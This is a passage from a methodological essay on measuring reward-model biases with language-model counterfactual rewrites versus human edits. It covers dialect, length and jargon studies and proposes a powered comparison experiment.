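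Across the eight helpfulness excerpts in the appendix, the average effect is 0.033 with a single rewrite and 0.004 with a double rewrite. Seven of the original answers were helpful, and content lost in rewriting distorts the estimate most for such answers. Reber and colleagues treat the large differences between single and double rewrites as evidence that the second rewrite is crucial. That's right for vowels and typos, but for helpfulness the single rewrite may sometimes be closer to the truth. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap between the naive and RATE estimates for helpfulness to confounding in the naive one.

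### Checking the rewrites themselves

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of counterfactuals "has no ground truth" and that judging it is ultimately subjective, but they say that in practice it isn't too hard to judge by reading the rewrites. By reading them, they found that GPT-4o sometimes answered a question it was supposed to rewrite, so they told it not to. They also found that sentiment makes little sense for neutral questions. After two rewrites, a question about whether to fold clothes to be the same size or perfectly square became one about whether to make them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

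Later work has tested the effects of adding and removing a feature separately. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to describe the features of a response that a reward model favours. To test a description, another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the lower reward rises and the higher one falls.

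He and colleagues also had two language models rate the quality of rewrites for 50 pairs of responses from 1 to 10. With a plain instruction, rewrites that added a feature averaged 9.38 and 9.44, while those that removed one averaged 7.97 and 8.43. This suggests that the quality of a rewrite does depend on its direction. The gap nearly disappeared when they also gave the rewriter the passages to change and dropped features that didn't clearly distinguish the two responses. Rewrites that removed a feature then averaged 9.32 and 9.19. But there was still no human reference, and one of the two judges, GPT-5-mini, had written the rewrites.

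A highly rated rewrite can also change more than the intended attribute. In one printed example, a confused answer about waves ends by asking whether there are water waves on the moon. The rewriter had to add an invitation to specify which kind of wave the user meant, and it replaced the question about the moon with that invitation. The reward rose from −4.16 to −1.69. Removing such an invitation from a much better answer lowered the reward by only 0.31, so part of the larger change may come from deleting the question about the moon.

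One remedy is to hold the most likely off-target concept fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrite to create pairs of responses for people to judge, and aimed for roughly equal lengths when varying the amount of jargon. This protects against differences in length, but only because the researchers knew to look for them. Direction-dependent errors therefore weaken a major advantage of RATE, which is that researchers don't need to list possible confounders in advance. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses rewrites to correct the biases of language models acting as judges, and its results are likewise accurate in theory only when systematic errors are small relative to the effect being measured.

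Researchers could also plant an effect of known size in the reward model. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) inject artificial biases to measure how many their search method detects. To test RATE in a similar way, we could add 1 point to the reward of every helpful answer. The estimated effect of helpfulness should then rise by 1, and a smaller rise would mean that the rewrites often fail to change helpfulness. If we instead added 0.01 points per word, the estimate should stay the same. In the invented example above, it would rise by 0.5 because the helpful version is 50 words longer, revealing the bias that the stability tests missed.

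## What human evidence exists for reward models?

In a direct test, a person and a language model would edit the same response toward the same goal, and a reward model would score both edits. A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no such study.

In some research on reward models, people write edits, check edits that software produced, or choose between two responses. Only the human-written edits could serve as a reference in the way CEBaB's edits do for classifiers.

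### Translating between dialects

In the closest study, *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) ran 17 reward models on pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American Language (AAL) and one in White Mainstream English. For one collection of pairs, people had translated 2,365 AAL texts, mostly tweets, into mainstream English. For the other, a program had translated 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, into AAL.

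The program follows fixed rules, which people checked. Three speakers of African American Language (AAL) judged ten grammar rules and found each one acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL checked ten more rules, which change spellings to reflect pronunciation. They rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

The two collections gave very different results. The table shows the average advantage of mainstream English, divided by a standard deviation, for six of the models.

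| Reward model | Rule-based translations | Human translations |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| FsfairX | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.68 | −0.07 |

All 17 models favoured mainstream English when tested with rule-based translations. With human translations, only six did, while nine favoured AAL and two showed no significant difference. The models' bias rankings under the two sets of translations were only weakly correlated (about 0.2). Qwen1.5 had the smallest bias toward mainstream English in one set and the largest in the other.

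Tweets are unlike the answers in RewardBench, and because they have no prompts, the reward models scored them with an empty one. Mire and colleagues think this mismatch explains part of the disagreement, so not all of it should be attributed to who did the translating.

The direction of translation also differs. The program translated into AAL, so its mistakes lower the score of the AAL text. One of its answers, for example, has "uploat" for "upload", which a reward model may treat as a typo. The people translated into mainstream English, so any clumsy wording lowers the score of the mainstream text. Even if a reward model had no dialect bias, these errors would make it look biased against AAL in the program's translations and in favour of AAL in the human ones. To separate the explanations, AAL speakers would have to translate RewardBench-style answers themselves. Mire and colleagues suggest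 collecting such data.

### Responses that people have improved

Human edits also exist for ordinary chatbot responses. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 14,461 responses that one group of annotators revised using another group's feedback. The edits are intended for training models to revise text, but anyone could run a reward model on both versions of each response.

The result would be hard to interpret, though, because the editors fixed whatever problems were raised in the feedback. One edit might correct a fact, add an example and remove a repetition, so the difference in reward would measure the combined effect of these changes rather than the effect of any one attribute.

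*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tests reward models on creative writing for which both the edits and the preferences are human. Professional writers improved AI-generated paragraphs, making about eight edits per paragraph. Three writers then ranked the versions of each text.

Skywork-8B, a reward model with 93% accuracy on RewardBench, agreed with the writers on 54.2% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The test has 603 distinct pairs, so the margin of error is about four points and the result is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also includes paragraphs edited by language models, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for human and model edits.

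They also trained their own reward model on human edits from this collection. When they applied the writers' edits to a draft one at a time, the draft's score rose by a median of 0.2 points per edit on a ten-point scale. This shows that a reward model's scores can reflect small human edits, but this model was trained on such edits, so the result may not hold for other reward models.

### Human choices between model rewrites

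In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people supplied only the preferences. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair using the double rewrite, and the paper describes no human check of whether the rewrites changed only the intended attribute. Three people then chose the better response in each of 100 pairs per attribute. For vagueness, the three were the paper's own authors, because the questions required expertise.

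The four reward models tested chose the longer response in 60.1% of pairs on average, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the response with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and the human majority chose it in 20.9%. The rates were much closer for structure, with the models choosing the more structured response 89.5% of the time and people choosing it about as often.

People and reward models judged the same pairs, so the gap for length is good evidence that they react differently to these texts. It is weaker evidence that length causes the difference. In the paper's example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions cortisol and recommends 30 minutes a day, which makes it more technical and more specific. The structure pairs may also be flawed, because the printed instruction for making a structured answer less structured is a copy of the one for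 removing flattery. This may only be a mistake in the appendix, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the pairs don't isolate structure.

The human choices are also noisy. For length, the reported agreement between judges is 71.9%, where a unanimous verdict counts as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as 2/3. Random choices would give about 75%, or slightly less if judges sometimes declared a tie. The overall preference for shorter responses is too strong to be chance, but the verdict on any single pair means little. Bharadwaj and colleagues also count how often a reward model disagrees with the human majority on individual pairs, but even a perfect model of human preferences would often disagree with such noisy verdicts.

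Even perfectly reliable preferences couldn't tell us whether a rewrite-based effect is correct, because the effect describes the reward model and not the people.

### Why results for review classifiers may not carry over

In CEBaB, model rewrites gave effects fairly close to those from human edits, but this may not hold for reward models, which have not been tested directly. The rewriting errors are probably similar, but they may affect the results differently.

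A classifier's probabilities can't go above 1, which hides many small changes. Suppose a two-class classifier computes an internal score z and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If polishing a text raises z from 3 to 4, the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.98. A reward model has no such final step, so an increase of 1 in its score appears in full.

Polish also matters more for a reward model. Typos are mostly irrelevant to predicting a diner's star rating, but people who compare two chatbot answers may well prefer the tidier one, and reward models learn from such comparisons. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a user asks for a restaurant review, and two editors have to make the response critical of the food.

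| Version | Predicted stars | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original: praises the food, has typos | 4 | 1.0 |
| Human edit: criticizes the food, keeps the typos | 2 | 0.4 |
| Model rewrite: criticizes the food, corrects the typos | 2 | 1.3 |

The classifier gives an effect of −2 stars for both edits, so the human and the model agree perfectly. For the reward model, the human edit gives 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the model rewrite gives 1.3 − 1.0 = +0.3. The correction of the typos is worth 0.9 points, enough to reverse the sign. (A double rewrite would remove this particular error if both rewrites were equally polished.)

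The size of this error depends on the original text. When Reber and colleagues planted typos in a review, the first rewrite raised its reward, but it left the reward of a review without typos at −5.2. Chatbot responses usually contain few typos, so corrected spelling may matter less for them than for restaurant reviews.

However, rewriting can affect rewards in other ways. *reWordBench* (2025) found that leading reward models are brittle under small changes that preserve the text's meaning or the correct ranking of responses. Language models made some of these changes, and people checked only a small sample. *Not X, but When* (2026), a narrower study of a Mandarin writing habit, used five reward models to score answers and reordered versions of them. In one set of 57 pairs, FsfairX scored the two versions differently in 46, and the same ordering scored higher in 36 of those.

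*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models' preferences persist after paraphrasing. This is compatible with the other findings, because paraphrasing can shift the rewards of two responses without changing which is higher. An effect estimate would include that shift, but a benchmark that only checks the order would miss it.

It is also hard to predict whether a language model's style will raise or lower the reward. *ReMoDetect* (2024) trains a reward model further to widen the gap between its scores for language models' text and for human writing, then uses the scores to detect language models' text. But in comparisons by Chakrabarty and colleagues, Skywork-8B scored paragraphs by well-known authors higher than language models' imitations of them 90.3% of the time.

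Editing a response can also change how well it answers the prompt, a problem that doesn't arise with standalone reviews. The prompt's wording can matter too. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on rule-based translations, and for 13 of them the advantage of mainstream English was larger when the prompt was also in mainstream English.

Finally, it is often unclear what a minimal edit would be. An editor can make a review's description of the food negative by changing a few words, but an unhelpful answer may need an entirely new text. Wang and colleagues left out responses that most annotators had rated "not helpful" for this reason. The general-purpose responses they kept averaged about 1,700 characters. The mean change in length was only 34 characters, but the standard deviation was 758. Two careful people could make the same answer more helpful in very different ways, so a single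 human edit is a weak reference for helpfulness.

### The missing experiment

A direct comparison is feasible and would be useful for current work. For example, He and colleagues used rewrites to test descriptions of what a reward model favours. For FsfairX, 48% of the descriptions from their best explainer passed in both directions. A description that fails may be wrong, or the rewriter may have made a poor edit. Human edits of the same responses would help distinguish these cases.

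The experiment would give a person and a language model the same ordinary prompts and responses, with the same instruction for editing each response, such as "make this answer less technical and change nothing else". As in CEBaB, neither should see scores from the model being explained. A second person should edit at least some of the responses, to show how much two people's edits differ. Reviewers could also check for changes in length, structure and register, which *HARVE* (2026) tries to keep constant in its matched pairs of good and flawed responses.

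Several reward models would then score everything. For response i, the quantity of interest is

dᵢ = R(model rewriteᵢ) − R(human editᵢ)

As with classifiers, the original response's reward cancels out of d. The mean of d shows whether the model's edits score higher or lower on average than the human edits, and its spread shows how much that difference varies between responses.

To detect a mean gap of δ, measured in standard deviations of d, with 80% power at the 5% level, one needs

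n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/δ)² = (2.8/δ)²

Detecting a gap of δ = 0.1 takes (2.8/0.1)² = 784 responses. A gap of 0.2 takes only 196, and a gap of 0.05 takes 3,136. If d has a standard deviation of 1.5 reward points, δ = 0.1 is a gap of 0.15 points. That would hardly matter for an attribute with an effect of 3 points, but it would be half of an effect of 0.3 points. Using more reward models doesn't reduce the number of responses needed, because they all score the same texts.

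The 784 responses should all be edited in one direction, and another 784 in the opposite direction. If one set mixed both directions equally, the polish that the model adds to every rewrite would cancel out of the average effect, but every individual estimate would still be wrong.

The collection used by Chakrabarty and colleagues could provide a cheap pilot. Its test set has 201 AI-generated drafts, apparently with a human edit and a model edit of each. This sample is large enough to detect a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, but only for edits meant to improve the writing in general.

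### What the results would mean

The experiment should also include double rewrites, since Reber and colleagues recommend them. The original no longer cancels in this comparison, so one must compute both effects in full and subtract one from the other. The average effect in one direction has four possible combinations of results.

| Single rewrites differ from human edits? | Double rewrites differ from human edits? | Likely explanation |
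|---|---|---|
| yes | no | The model makes an off-target change in both directions, such as adding polish, and the second rewrite removes its effect. |
| yes | yes | The model's errors depend on the direction of the edit, or the human edits are wrong. |
| no | yes | The second rewrite causes damage, for example because it can't restore deleted content. |
| no | no | The choice of editor makes little difference to the average. |

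If single rewrites differ from human edits and double rewrites don't, that would be the best evidence yet for the double rewrite, because it would cover real attributes with nonzero effects. If both differ, a copy editor could correct the spelling and grammar of the human edits, without changing the attribute, to test whether these errors explain the gap. If the gap remains, reviewers should look for differences in content, length or the strength of the change.

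Claiming that there is no difference requires a stricter test than failing to find one. With 784 responses, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.07 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Showing that the gap is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, with 80% power when the true gap is zero, takes about 860 responses.

Agreement between human and model edits would not prove that the estimates are correct, since people and models can make the same mistakes. When Wang and colleagues' annotators improved answers about code, the answers grew by 782 characters on average. A language model would probably lengthen them too, so both sets of edits could give the same estimate for the effect of helpfulness, and both estimates would include the effect of length. Agreement would be more convincing for an attribute such as jargon, where an editor can replace words without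 adding much text.

Human edits and model rewrites could also agree on average but disagree on individual responses. If the rewards for a human edit and a model rewrite differ about as much as those for two human edits, the rewriting model is as good a substitute as another person. If they differ much more, model rewrites might still work for estimating a reward model's overall bias, but not for explaining why it gave a particular answer a low score.
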